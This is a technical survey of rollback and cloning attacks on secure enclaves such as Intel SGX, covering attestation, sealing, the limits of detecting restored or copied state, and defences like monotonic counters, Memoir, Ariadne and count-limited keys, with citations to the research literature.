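# Rollback and cloning attacks on secure enclaves, and whether running copies can be counted

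## Enclaves, sealed data and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a program running in memory that the processor shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hardware's owner. Companies use enclaves to process secrets on computers they do not trust. Limiting the number of running copies is harder than protecting secrets when the computer's owner has a motive to break the limit. Shielded memory keeps the owner from reading or altering the program, but it does not obviously keep them from starting it twice or restarting it with an old saved state. Dang and Chang (2019) noted in *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications* that it was unclear how an enclave could even find out whether another process was running the same code, let alone count such processes.

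People want this kind of limit for different reasons. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, wanted its users to be able to recover account data with a short PIN, which is safe only if nobody can try thousands of guesses. The Signal blog post *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (jlund, 2019) describes an enclave that counts failed guesses and stops at a maximum, such as five, even if Signal is the one guessing. A second copy of that enclave with its own count would allow five more guesses. Software licensors want to stop a customer who paid for one copy from running ten. The paper *SecureLease* (2022) starts from the observation that an attacker cannot modify a program inside an enclave but can execute it as often as they like. The patent text *Enclave handling on an execution platform* describes the same problem for services that run on the licensee's own hardware. Some writers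 on digital minds, meaning minds that run as software, have proposed limits on copying them, which somebody would have to enforce.

### The hardware

Hardware that provides this shielding is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Much of the research on copied and restored enclaves concerns one TEE, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which extends the processor's instruction set to shield a single program or part of one. According to *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016), SGX is meant to provide integrity and privacy on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the hypervisor (which runs several virtual machines on one physical machine).

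Newer TEEs shield a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, from its host. The main examples are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). TDX isolates the guest operating system and its applications from the cloud host, the hypervisor and other virtual machines, according to Intel's product brief *Bringing versatility to the data center*. Existing software runs without changes, but the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and code that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, is larger because it includes an entire operating system. The host still handles starting, stopping and storage, so the questions about copies also apply to confidential virtual machines, though SGX is smaller and easier to analyze.

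SGX began as a technology for copy protection. As jlund describes it, a media company could use an enclave on a customer's computer to check that the player was authentic and would not leak the film. That use is mostly gone. Intel deprecated SGX in its desktop and laptop Core processors from the 11th generation onwards, and says on a support page that the newer machines therefore cannot play copy-protected Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. SGX is still available on servers, and the Xeon 6+ processors that Intel (2026) announced in June 2026 include both SGX and TDX. In the cloud the roles are reversed, because the customer wants the protection and the cloud provider owns the machine.

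### What the operator controls

The operator is whoever controls the machine, its operating system, its storage and its network, and may be a cloud company, a licensee or an intruder. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues), which describes the third generation of Signal's PIN service, also considers a malicious employee of the service who has no physical access to the machines but can freely start them, shut them down and change the software they run.

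Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) model the operator's powers in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*. The operator can start, terminate and restart an enclave at will, and can run several instances of it at once, where an instance is one running execution of a program. Everything the enclave sends, receives or stores passes through the operator, who can change it, drop it, reorder it or replay it later. The operator cannot tamper with the code and data inside the enclave, or swap in a different program once the enclave exists.

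Intel's developer guide for SGX (2018) describes how little an enclave program controls. An enclave cannot execute input and output instructions, so it must call ordinary software to reach a disk or a network. An attacker who controls that software can discard a request to write a file and report that the write succeeded. The operator also chooses which of the enclave's functions to call, in what order and with what inputs. The operating system can interrupt an enclave, which then resumes as though the interruption had never occurred. SGX does not itself supply a trusted clock that the program could use to measure the gap.

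The processor sets aside a region of protected memory, the enclave page cache, and records which page belongs to which enclave. If software outside an enclave tries to access that enclave's pages, the hardware aborts the access, regardless of the software's privilege level (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026, *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*). The processor encrypts enclave data before sending it to main memory. The trusted computing base is therefore the processor's hardware and firmware plus the code inside the enclave.

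Attackers have extracted secrets from secure hardware before. Connell and colleagues responded by splitting each user's secret across three kinds of TEE in three companies' clouds, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. The description below assumes that the hardware works as its makers intended.

### Loading and measurement

Untrusted software loads an enclave from an ordinary file, so the processor measures the enclave to make tampering detectable. As the loader copies the file into protected memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, the processor hashes each page, 256 bytes at a time. The hash covers the pages' contents, positions and security flags. When loading ends, the processor stores the final 256-bit hash in a register named MRENCLAVE and accepts no further changes to it. This number, called the enclave's measurement, serves as the identity of the code. Changing one byte of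 the code or the order of two pages produces a different measurement.

The file also carries a certificate with the expected measurement and the developer's public key and signature. The processor checks the signature and compares the expected measurement with the one it has just computed. If they differ, the enclave does not start. If they match, the processor stores a hash of the public key in another register, MRSIGNER, which identifies the developer.

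This check does not stop anyone from modifying an enclave, signing the result with their own key and running it on the processor. But the modified enclave will have a different MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, so the protection depends on other parties checking those values and refusing to deal with it.

Both values depend only on the file, so loading the same file gives the same two values on any machine and any date.

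### Attestation

SGX software ships without secrets because anyone who has the program file can read it. Keys and passwords are sent later over the network, and the sender first needs evidence about the program that will receive them. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a statement, signed by the hardware, that particular code is running inside a genuine TEE. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) described the exchange while Intel was still developing SGX.

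1. The service provider sends a challenge with a nonce, a random number that keeps anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. It combines the public key with its response to the challenge, and puts a hash of the two into a free data field of a report. The processor fills in the rest, including MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER and a flag that shows whether the enclave is in debug mode, which leaves its memory open to inspection.
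3. The report carries an authentication code that only an enclave on the same processor can check. A special enclave from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks it and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify. The signed result is a quote.
4. The provider verifies the signature and compares the identities in the quote with those it is willing to accept. If they match, it encrypts the secret so that only the holder of the fresh private key can read it. The operator carries the ciphertext to the enclave but cannot open it.

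A quote shows that at least one instance of the right code was running when the nonce arrived, but it is a poor basis for counting instances. In the original signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, processors belong to a group with a single public key, so a verifier learns that some genuine processor signed but not which one. Intel chose this to keep services from tracking users. In the scheme's fully anonymous mode, two quotes with the same measurement might come from one machine or from two. A pseudonymous mode lets a verifier recognise a machine it has verified before. From the third generation on, Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors support only attestation with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm, which leaves data centres less dependent on Intel's infrastructure.

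Identifying the machine would not reveal how many instances of an enclave are running on it either. Intel's developer guide states that the automatically generated data in two instances' reports cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, a developer can have each instance generate a random number and include it in its report. This works only for instances that attest, because the verifier cannot detect one that never contacts it.

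*SecureLease* puts the round trip to the remote server at more than a second, so requiring a fresh attestation before every run is too slow for a program that finishes in milliseconds. Anati and colleagues expected many services to attest rarely, for instance once at enrolment, and to leave the enclave with a key that it must store for later connections.

### Sealing

An enclave loses everything in its memory, including any keys, when someone closes it or the application around it, or when the machine hibernates or shuts down. The enclave therefore encrypts what it needs to keep and gives the result to the operator to store, a process called sealing.

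The enclave requests a sealing key from the processor, encrypts and authenticates its data with that key, erases the key from memory, and passes out the ciphertext together with a record of the request. After a restart, the new instance takes both back, repeats the request, receives the same key, decrypts the data and checks that nobody has altered it. Nobody has to store the key, because the processor derives it afresh each time. Leaving out some settings such as the debug flag, the derivation has this form:

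*sealing key = F(processor secret, owner's value, identity, security version, key ID)*

F is a one-way function. The key ID is a random number that the enclave picks when it seals data, and it is stored unencrypted beside the ciphertext. The machine's owner can change the owner's value to cut off access to all sealed data at once, for example before lending the machine to somebody, and change it back later to restore access.

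The enclave can use either of the two registers as the identity. Sealing to the code's identity uses MRENCLAVE, so only the same code on the same processor can derive the key. If the developer fixes a bug, the new version cannot read the old version's data. Anati and colleagues recommend this option when that is the desired effect, as with a login credential that the provider would rather revoke and replace after somebody finds a vulnerability.

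Sealing to the developer's identity uses MRSIGNER and a product number. Any enclave that the same developer has signed under that product number can derive the key, so an upgraded program can read data that an earlier version sealed. An enclave can request keys for its own security version or earlier ones but not later ones, so an old release with a known vulnerability cannot open data that the patched release sealed. Because the security version tracks releases of the code and not the age of sealed files, an operator can still replace today's file with one saved last month.

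Two properties of this scheme affect any limit on copies. First, an enclave's memory disappears when the enclave stops, so a program that must keep data across restarts, such as a count of failed guesses, depends on the data it gets back from outside. Second, the sealing key is the same for every instance of the same code on the same processor. Anati and colleagues write that sealing to the code's identity produces a key "available to any instance of this exact enclave". Intel's guide calls this a basic premise of keeping data secret across power cycles.

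Every instance of the same enclave code on a processor receives the same sealing key. The processor treats a program that restarts after a power cut as a new instance, so if each instance received a new key, no enclave could read what it had sealed before the cut. But a second instance that the operator starts alongside the first also receives the key. It can then read whatever the first one sealed, including secrets that a provider released after attesting only the first.

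Sealing ties the saved data to one processor, so the operator cannot carry the file to another machine and unseal it there. But on the original machine, only system resources limit the number of instances, as Briongos and colleagues point out. One of those resources, protected memory, has grown from half a gigabyte on the small Xeon E chips of 2021 to 512 gigabytes on the Xeon 6 chips of 2024, according to Intel's list of server processors with SGX.

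## Why an enclave cannot tell that it has been restored or copied

An operator who cannot read or change an enclave's saved state can still choose which version to load and how many instances to load it into. In a rollback attack, the operator restarts the enclave with authentic but outdated state. In a cloning attack, the operator runs two or more instances when only one should be running. Either attack can give a program two diverging histories, and both are called forking attacks.

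Rollback and cloning attacks target state continuity. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, sets two requirements for it. An attacker must not be able to push a program into a state that it could not properly have reached, and a crash must not leave the program unable to continue. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a program that never restarts is safe from rollback. Meeting both is hard, and the hardware does not do it. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on servers that vote to agree on a shared record, notes that TEEs still lack state continuity, so an operator can roll a server back after it has voted and have it vote again.

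### An old balance

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates rollback with a payment program whose enclave enforces an account balance. The account starts at 300. The attacker, who controls the machine, sends 100 to one user and 200 to another. The balance is now zero, and the enclave would refuse a further payment. The attacker then restarts the enclave and gives it the file it sealed when the balance was 300. The enclave loads the file and approves a payment of 100 to a third user. The account has now paid out 400 from a balance of 300, and the enclave still records a balance of 200.

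Encryption does not stop an attacker from replaying an old file, because the attacker does not need to read it. Authentication does not stop this either, because it lets the enclave check that the right code on the right processor produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, and both are true of the old file. Parno and colleagues call such a snapshot "internally consistent and cryptographically sound". *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes replayed data passing both decryption and integrity checks.

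The enclave cannot tell from a sealed file alone whether the file is the latest version. When the enclave seals a newer version, the old file becomes out of date, but its contents do not change. Adding a version number to the file does not solve this, because the enclave would still need to know the current number to compare it with.

Programs commonly protect themselves against repeated messages by remembering which ones they have already received. That defence fails here because, as Parno and colleagues point out, a rollback reverts the recipient's own state, including its record of past messages.

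A running enclave can catch some rollbacks by keeping a hash of its latest saved data in protected memory and checking whatever it reads from disk against that hash. This check detects what *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) calls an online rollback, an attack on a program while it is running. An attacker can evade the check by crashing the program, which wipes the hash, and then replacing the disk's contents with an older version. This offline rollback works equally well against confidential virtual machines, which protect memory but not the disk. A program that never uses the disk directly is also vulnerable if it relies on a database that does.

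### Two instances from one state

Cloning needs no old file at all. Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, show this with an enclave that they assume to be already safe from rollback. They model it as a state machine: it starts in state S0, and each new state is a function F of the current state and the next input. Fed three inputs in order, one honest instance moves through

*S1 = F(S0, I1), S2 = F(S1, I2), S3 = F(S2, I3).*

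The attacker instead starts two instances, E and E′, and gives S0 to both. E receives I1 and I2 and ends in S2. E′ receives only I3 and ends in

*S′3 = F(S0, I3).*

In this model, S0 is a balance of 300, and the inputs are requests to pay 100, 200 and 100. A single instance approves the first two and refuses the third. With two instances, E pays out 300 and ends with a balance of zero, while E′ pays out 100 and ends with 200. Both followed their code, and both can seal their final state with the same genuine key. After the next restart, the operator has two valid files to choose from.

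The operator can also divide users between the instances. Matetic and colleagues mention sending all updates to one instance and all queries to the other, so that people who ask for current data get data that never changes.

*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation for rollback and cloning, which shows how similar they are. An enclave in state S0 takes input I1 and reaches state S1. The operator then gives input I2 either to the same enclave restarted from S0, or to a second instance that also began from S0. Both end in state F(S0, I2), which I1 has not affected.

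Whether the operator needs a rollback to create a fork depends on how many instances run at once. A fork means that some state has two different successors. If only one instance runs at a time, and each new one loads the latest saved state, then every state follows from the one before and the states form a single chain. To create a second successor, the operator has to return the enclave to an earlier state. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore state that with a single instance, a forking attack always involves at least one rollback. With two instances it need not involve any, because both can load S0 while S0 is still the latest state.

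This also means that copies can do harm in this model only if they overlap in time, at least if the enclave has protection against rollback. If E′ starts only after E has sealed S2, it loads S2, processes I3 and arrives at S3, just as a single instance would have.

Some enclaves save no changing state, so there is nothing to roll back, but an operator can still profit from cloning them. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a blockchain in which an enclave performs useful work and then draws a random number. A high enough number gives the machine's owner the right to add the next block. An owner who runs many instances on the same task gets many draws and publishes the best one.

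### What SGX does block

Briongos and Soriente distinguish two ways of copying a program. Live cloning copies a running process together with its memory, so the copy continues from where the original was. SGX limits this by design, because the operator cannot copy one enclave's encrypted memory pages and assign them to another.

Non-live cloning copies only the code and the saved state, then starts the program from them. This works only on the original machine, because the sealing key depends on both the processor and the code.

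The barrier between machines also makes an enclave with saved state awkward to move, and tools that make it movable can weaken the barrier. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes an operator who copies a data package marked version 1, lets the enclave run on to version 4 on the first machine, and then starts the enclave on a second machine with the version 1 package. The second machine's version record is also at 1, so the enclave accepts the outdated package.

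### Extra guesses at a PIN

Chu and colleagues give a short program for a service that releases a secret to anyone who enters the right PIN and blocks the account after ten attempts. The program reads the number of attempts from a file, adds one, refuses if the result is above ten, writes the new number to disk, and only then compares the PIN. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker limited to ten attempts has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it.

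With rollback, the attacker makes ten guesses, crashes the enclave, restores the disk to its state before the first guess, and starts again. The enclave correctly enforces its ten-guess limit in every round, but a thousand rounds cover every possible PIN.

With cloning, the attacker starts many instances while the saved number is still zero. *ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) describes this attack on a login service that allows three attempts per account. Each extra instance gives the attacker three more attempts. For the service with a limit of ten, an attacker with a thousand instances could try every four-digit PIN without handing over an old file.

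The order of steps in the program also matters. Chu and colleagues point out that if the program answered before forcing the new number onto the disk, the attacker could cut the power between each answer and the write. The disk would still hold the latest saved state, so this is not a rollback, and perfect rollback protection would not stop it.

### The same view after a crash and after an attack

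It is tempting to think that more careful code could notice the deception. It can't, and the argument is short.

1. When an instance starts, its protected memory holds only what came from the program file. Whatever earlier instances had in memory is gone.
2. The processor gives the instance the same sealing key that it gave to earlier instances of the same code. It also supplies random numbers, which carry no information about the past.
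3. Everything else reaches the instance through the operator, including the saved file, messages from users and the time of day.
4. Now compare two histories. In the honest one, the enclave sealed a balance of 300, the power failed, and the operator returned that file. In the other, the enclave sealed 300, then 200, then zero, and the operator stopped it and returned the first file. The code, the key and the file are the same in both. The operator can pass on the same messages in both, and hold back any that would reveal the later payments.
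5. What a program does depends only on its code and on what it receives, including its random numbers. It is therefore exactly as likely to accept the file in one history as in the other.

A program that always recovers from an honest crash therefore also accepts every such rollback. Always refusing the rollback would mean never recovering from the crash. This is true whatever the program's code is. Chu and colleagues call offline rollback undetectable by the recovering program, and Matetic and colleagues trace the problem to the processor, which keeps no state between executions of an enclave.

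The same reasoning applies to cloning. When a machine runs two instances of an enclave instead of one, each has its own protected memory, which the other cannot read. If the instances try to announce themselves to each other, their messages pass through the operator, who can drop them. The processor has to keep the two apart internally to protect their memory, but Briongos and Soriente note that SGX gives an enclave no mechanism for distinguishing itself from a clone.

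The one exception is that an enclave can detect a copy running at the same time on the same processor. The two instances compete for the processor's cache, the small fast memory next to its cores, and the resulting delays, unlike messages, do not pass through the operator. Briongos and Soriente built a clone detector on this effect, but it cannot detect that a file is old.

### Random identifiers

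Suppose that every instance draws a long random number when it starts and uses it as its name. Two instances will then almost certainly have different names, but it is hard to decide what should happen to the name when an instance restarts.

If the instance keeps its name only in memory, every crash erases it, and the enclave has a new name whether it was restarted honestly, rolled back or cloned. If the instance seals the name with its state, a rollback restores the name along with the old balance, and a clone that loads the same file takes the same name. Either way, the enclave cannot tell from its name whether it has been rolled back or cloned.

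An instance's name is more useful to outsiders than to the enclave itself. Wilde and colleagues describe enclaves that generate a new key pair at every start and never save it. In Twilight, a payment network that works this way, a dishonest participant might run two instances and pass the same encrypted payment to both, hoping to claim it twice. The second instance cannot open the payment because the sender encrypted it with the first instance's public key.

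Fresh keys work because somebody keeps track of which key is valid. Twilight, for example, uses a program on a blockchain to bind each payment channel to particular keys. In general, a system needs a register of current keys and a procedure for replacing a crashed instance's key with its successor's. Fresh keys do not protect against rollback if the enclave seals its state to disk.

Some TEEs label their instances. The internet draft *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), which specifies how to describe AMD's confidential virtual machines to a verifier, uses the report ID in an SEV-SNP attestation report to identify the instance. But to limit the number of instances, a verifier still has to keep a record of the labels it has accepted.

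### What would separate the two cases

The argument assumes that nothing inside the enclave's protection survives a restart and that the operator can withhold or replay everything that comes from outside. A remedy has to make one of these assumptions false.

An outside party can detect a rollback by keeping track of the latest version of the enclave's data. In *Fidelius* (2018), a system for protecting what people type into a compromised web browser, the web server keeps a revision number and increases it whenever the enclave's locally stored data changes. When the enclave restarts, the server sends it the number at the end of attestation. If the number in the stored data does not match, somebody has restored an old file or deleted a newer one.

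An enclave that requests its latest state from an outside source must be able to check that the answer is new as well as authentic. Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, in *Giving State to the Stateless*, consider an enclave that stores its encrypted state on a public ledger, a shared record that nobody can erase, and runs only when it receives the ledger's contents with a proof of publication. The operator can defeat this check by supplying last week's copy of the ledger with last week's proof, since both are genuine. The enclave therefore needs to draw a nonce after it restarts, include it in its request, and accept only an authenticated answer that contains the same nonce. An answer recorded earlier will contain a different one. The operator can still block the exchange, but the enclave can refuse to run without a valid answer.

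A fresh and truthful answer about the latest state does not by itself stop cloning. If two instances ask before either has changed anything, both correctly receive the answer S0. The outside party must also decide which instance may continue, for example by accepting only one successor to each state or by registering one instance's key and rejecting the other's. It must keep its own memory intact as well, and Kaptchuk and colleagues object that a remote server or a small cluster of machines is open to the same attacks as the enclave it helps.

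Their own design instead makes repetition useless. Before each step, the operator must commit to the program's next input on the ledger. The enclave checks that the number of commitments matches the step it has reached and that the latest one matches the input it has received. It also derives its random numbers from the inputs, so the same step always gives the same result. The operator can still replay an old step, but only with the old input, and learns nothing new. For example, an attacker who rolled back a PIN service could resubmit the earlier guess but not try another. This only partly helps anyone who wants to limit running copies, because the operator can still run the step as often as they like, and nobody counts the extra runs.

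The other assumption no longer holds if the enclave has protected memory that survives restarts. The enclave can leave most of its state with the operator and keep only a short value that identifies the latest version, then check the state against that value when it restarts. Such memory makes the hardware more expensive, and purely software-based shielding cannot provide it. Kaptchuk and colleagues also cite attackers who got around it with fairly inexpensive physical and electronic methods. If the operator has destroyed the newest file, the enclave can recognise that the older ones are stale and refuse them, but it cannot recover the lost data. Chu and colleagues describe this as turning a rollback attack into a denial of service. Brandenburger and colleagues point to earlier designs that reduced the memory requirement to a monotonic counter, a protected number that software can read and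 increase but never decrease.

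## Monotonic counters and Intel's removal of them from SGX

A monotonic counter lets an enclave number the files it seals and check after a restart that it has received the highest-numbered one. Suppose the payment enclave's counter is at 7, and its latest file contains the number 7 and a balance of 300. A customer asks to pay 100.

1. The enclave increases the counter to 8.
2. It seals the new balance of 200 together with the number 8, and the operator stores the file.
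3. It releases the payment.
4. After a restart, the enclave reads the counter, opens the file it receives, and continues only if the two numbers match.

If the operator supplies the file that records a balance of 300, the enclave finds a 7 in the file and an 8 on the counter, and refuses the file. The operator cannot change the 7, because sealing protects the number as well as the balance.

*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) lists the requirements for a monotonic counter. Its value must survive a loss of power. No sequence of commands may restore an earlier value, and commands that arrive together must take effect one at a time. The counter must also sign its outputs along with a nonce, so that the operator cannot replay an old reading.

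A2M, a 2007 design by Chun and colleagues, put a whole append-only log into trusted hardware. In 2009, Levin and colleagues showed with TrInc that a counter and a key are enough. The TrInc chip signs each message together with a counter value that it never uses again, so nobody can produce two different signed messages with the same counter value. A counter alone does not stop cloning, because two instances can read the same value.

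### A crash between the two steps

In the protocol above, the enclave increases the counter before the new file is safely on disk. If the power fails between those steps, the counter is at 8 but the newest file is numbered 7, so the enclave will reject that file and every older one. Parno and colleagues point out that this lockout is permanent, because the counter will always be ahead of any file the operator can supply. An honest customer would therefore lose the balance.

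Accepting a file that is one behind the counter would let the honest machine recover, but it would also let an attacker go back one file after every step. With the PIN service that allows ten attempts, the attacker can guess, restart the enclave with the file from before the guess, and guess again. Both guesses produce a file that records one attempt. Repeating this from those two files gives two more guesses and two files that each record two attempts. Continuing this way raises the limit from ten guesses to twenty.

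Sealing first avoids the lockout. The enclave seals the new state with the number 8, the operator stores it, and only then does the enclave raise the counter to 8 and release the payment. If the power fails in between, the counter still reads 7 and the enclave continues from the old file, as though the request had never arrived. But an attacker can now collect several files with the same number:

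1. The balance is 300 and the counter is at 7. The attacker asks to pay 1. The enclave seals a balance of 299 with the number 8, and the attacker keeps the file and cuts the power before the counter moves.
2. The enclave restarts from the old file with a balance of 300. The attacker asks to pay 300. The enclave seals a balance of zero, again with the number 8, raises the counter to 8 and pays.
3. The attacker restarts the enclave and supplies the file with the balance of 299. Its number matches the counter, so the enclave accepts it.

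The two files share a number but differ in content, so a hash would tell them apart. Parno and colleagues considered a similar design that keeps a hash of the latest encrypted state and output in protected memory. The enclave carries out a request, encrypts the new state and the output, and gives both to the operator. The operator stores them and then asks the enclave to commit. The enclave updates the hash and decrypts the output only after receiving this second request.

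This scheme survives a crash at any moment, but Parno and colleagues rejected it because it calls the enclave twice for each request and lets the operator see the size of the encrypted output and how long the enclave took before deciding whether to commit. If wrong passwords take longer to process than right ones, the operator can tell that a guess has failed and never commit it, so the enclave never counts the failure.

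### Memoir and Ariadne

Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues built instead, lets a machine repeat its last request after a crash but accepts no other request in its place. Protected memory holds a summary of all the requests so far, in order:

*H0 = 0, Hn = Hash(Hn−1 || rn)*

Here rn is the nth request, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each saved file contains the summary of the requests that led to it.

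Before each request, the operator's software writes the latest file and the new request to disk. The enclave updates the summary in protected memory, then carries out the request. If the power fails before the new file reaches the disk, the operator supplies the previous file, which contains Hn−1, and the request rn. The enclave hashes Hn−1 and rn together and compares the result with the summary in protected memory. If they match, rn was the last request, and the enclave carries it out again to produce the missing file. If an attacker substitutes a different PIN guess, the hash doesn't match and the enclave refuses the request.

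As in the ledger design of Kaptchuk and colleagues, repetition is harmless only if the program gives the same answer each time. Under Memoir, a program generates any random numbers it needs from a secret seed in its saved state. The enclave must also update the summary before it starts work. Otherwise an attacker could cut the power as soon as they learned that a password was wrong, then try another from the same state.

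The hardware of the time made this hard to run. Parno and colleagues used the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor. Its specification required monotonic counters, but they only had to support one increase every five seconds. The chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, could be as small as 1,280 bytes and was expected to last about 100,000 writes. At one write a second, it would wear out in less than 28 hours.

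A second version of Memoir keeps most of the summary in a TPM register that resets to zero when the machine restarts. Just before shutdown, a routine condenses the register into non-volatile memory. This takes two writes per boot, and Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years at one boot a day. An attacker could cut the power before the routine runs, so Memoir also sets a bit in non-volatile memory that marks a zeroed register as invalid. The machine therefore needs a backup power supply so that the routine can run during an outage. If that supply fails on an honest machine, the enclave cannot distinguish this from an attack and refuses to continue, so a lockout is less likely but still possible.

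In *Ariadne* (2016), Strackx and Piessens looked for the least hardware that can both protect an enclave from rollback and let it recover from crashes. As in Memoir, an enclave that has accepted an input must either finish processing that input or never advance. Ariadne changes one bit of non-volatile memory for each update. This is the minimum for any design that relies on such memory, because memory that is identical before and after an update can't be used to distinguish the new file from the old one.

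Ordinary binary counting flips about two bits per step on average, and some steps flip more. Going from 7 to 8, for example, turns 0111 into 1000, which flips four. A Gray code orders the bit patterns so that each step flips exactly one bit, which matters for memory that wears out with writing. The sequence begins 000, 001, 011, 010, 110.

### Keys that work a limited number of times

In the schemes described so far, the counter only protects some other limit, such as a balance or a number of guesses. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed using it to directly limit how many times a key can be used, which makes theirs the earliest of these schemes relevant to copying itself. They called a key or a piece of encrypted data with such a limit a count-limited object. For example, Alice could give Bob a key that signs documents in her name, and Bob's TPM would stop using it after the tenth signature.

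This takes one counter per key. TPMs of version 1.2, then the latest, were required to store only four counters, and only one of them could be used between one boot and the next. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed keeping the counters in ordinary storage, as the leaves of a tree in which each node above the leaves holds a hash of the two nodes below it. Only the top hash, the root, stays inside the chip. To raise a counter, the host gives the chip the counter's current value and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. The chip recalculates the root from these. If the result matches the stored root, the chip increases the counter, then calculates and stores the new root. A tree with 32 levels has room for more than four billion counters, and each operation needs only 32 hashes of 20 bytes, or 640 bytes.

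The issuer of a key writes into it a condition that names a counter and a permitted range. Before the chip signs or decrypts anything with the key, it increases the counter and checks that the result is within the range. Copying the encrypted key gives the host no extra uses, because every copy refers to the same counter in the same chip.

Sarmenta and colleagues also worked out how such an object could move between machines. Suppose Alice has an unused key with a limit of ten uses. To pass four uses to Bob, her chip raises its counter by four, then encrypts a version of the key for Bob's chip with a limit of four. Alice keeps six, so the total is still ten. Bob can pass his share to someone else, or back to Alice, without asking the issuer. In another mode, holders can use the key as often as they want, but at most *n* machines can hold a usable copy at a time. Sarmenta and colleagues had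 in mind films and music that people could lend to each other like books.

This caps the number of chips that can use a key, which is close to capping copies. But a program that such a key unlocks could still run many times on one machine, unless something else prevented it. The cap also depends on every chip in the chain. A chip must pass the key only to another genuine TPM, so the object has to include the public key of an authority that certifies TPMs. A single compromised chip could give away as many copies as its owner wanted.

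The hash tree and the usage checks needed new TPM commands, so this was a proposal for future chips. *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*, a later paper by Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, used hardware that was already widely available but offered a weaker guarantee, that somebody would detect any use beyond the limit.

Ordinary products have since adopted limits on key use. Thales' *Object Usage Count* describes a setting for the company's hardware security modules, dedicated devices for storing keys. Once a key has performed its permitted number of operations, the device returns an error. The newer TPM 2.0 has a related feature for passwords. A test script in the source code of QEMU, a program that emulates computers, sets a limit of one use and checks that only the correct password counts toward it.

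### How Intel's counters worked

SGX has no monotonic counters of its own. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017) describes how Intel supplied them through the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small embedded computer in the chipset with its own firmware, a battery-backed clock and some storage that resists replay. An Intel enclave, the Platform Services Enclave (PSE), connects other developers' enclaves to the CSME.

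To increase a counter, an application's enclave goes through these steps:

1. It opens an encrypted session with the PSE. The two exchange reports that show they are running on the same machine.
2. It names the counter by its identifier. Each counter has an access rule based on the enclave's measurement, its developer's signing key, or both.
3. The PSE reads the counter from a database together with the hashes on the path to the root, recalculates the root, and compares it with the copy in the CSME.
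4. If they match, the PSE increases the counter, writes the changed entries back to the database, and sends the new root to the CSME.

Sarmenta and colleagues had proposed the same kind of tree for the TPM, also because protected storage is scarce and one hash can protect many counters.

Using this service adds the PSE, the CSME and the CSME's firmware to an enclave's trusted computing base. A remote party that wants to check the enclave has to check them too, and the PSE provides the details needed for attestation.

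The root hash also covers two random numbers. One identifies the pairing between the PSE and the CSME, and the CSME replaces the other whenever it detects that its replay protection has failed. If either number changes, the PSE starts a new database and every counter on the machine is lost. Cen and Zhang tell developers to design for this loss, which is easy to get wrong. If an enclave responds to a missing counter by creating a new one and carrying on from whatever file the operator supplies, any operator who can make the counters disappear can roll it back. The safe response is to refuse to continue, but this also locks out an honest customer whose machine has had a fault.

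The PSE also supplied trusted time, in whole seconds from a reference point. An enclave could use it to measure the time since its last check, even without a network connection, but not to learn the date. Each reading came with a value that changed if somebody reset the clock, for example by replacing the battery. Intel's sample code used both services to enforce a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. Cen and Zhang give the typical application as media licences, such as when a customer may have paid to play a film a certain number of times.

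### Slow, and soon worn out

Matetic and colleagues tested the counters in 2017. Incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the machine model, and reading one took 60 to 140. An enclave that saves its state after every request could therefore handle at most four to twelve requests a second. That is fast enough for one person typing a PIN but too slow for a busy payment server.

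The counters' storage was flash memory outside the processor, which the machine's start-up firmware, the BIOS, also used. After about 1.05 million writes it became unusable. For an enclave that updates its state every 250 milliseconds, the lifetime is

*1,050,000 × 0.25 seconds = 262,500 seconds,*

or almost exactly three days. At one update a minute, it is about two years. On Cen and Zhang's description, every change to any counter sends a new root hash to the CSME, so all the enclaves on a machine would presumably share this allowance, and one busy program could use it up for the rest.

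Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the BIOS battery deleted all the counters. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the service would work again. A machine's owner can easily do either. An enclave that follows Intel's advice would notice the loss and stop, so the owner could only destroy the enclave's data, which they could already do by destroying the machine. But a customer who replaced a flat battery would also lose the data.

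These are measurements of machines from 2017, and the service they describe has mostly disappeared since.

### The withdrawal

The counter service came to Linux with version 1.8 of Intel's platform software, the package that contains Intel's own enclaves. Sources differ on which version ended it. Intel's Linux release notes of April 2026 list the removal of the service's components under version 2.7.100, and add that calls to the service would return an error from then on (Intel, 2026). According to an Intel support page last reviewed in August 2021, support ended with version 2.9 of the software development kit (SDK), the separate package programmers use to build enclaves. A forum user, Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, gives 2.8.

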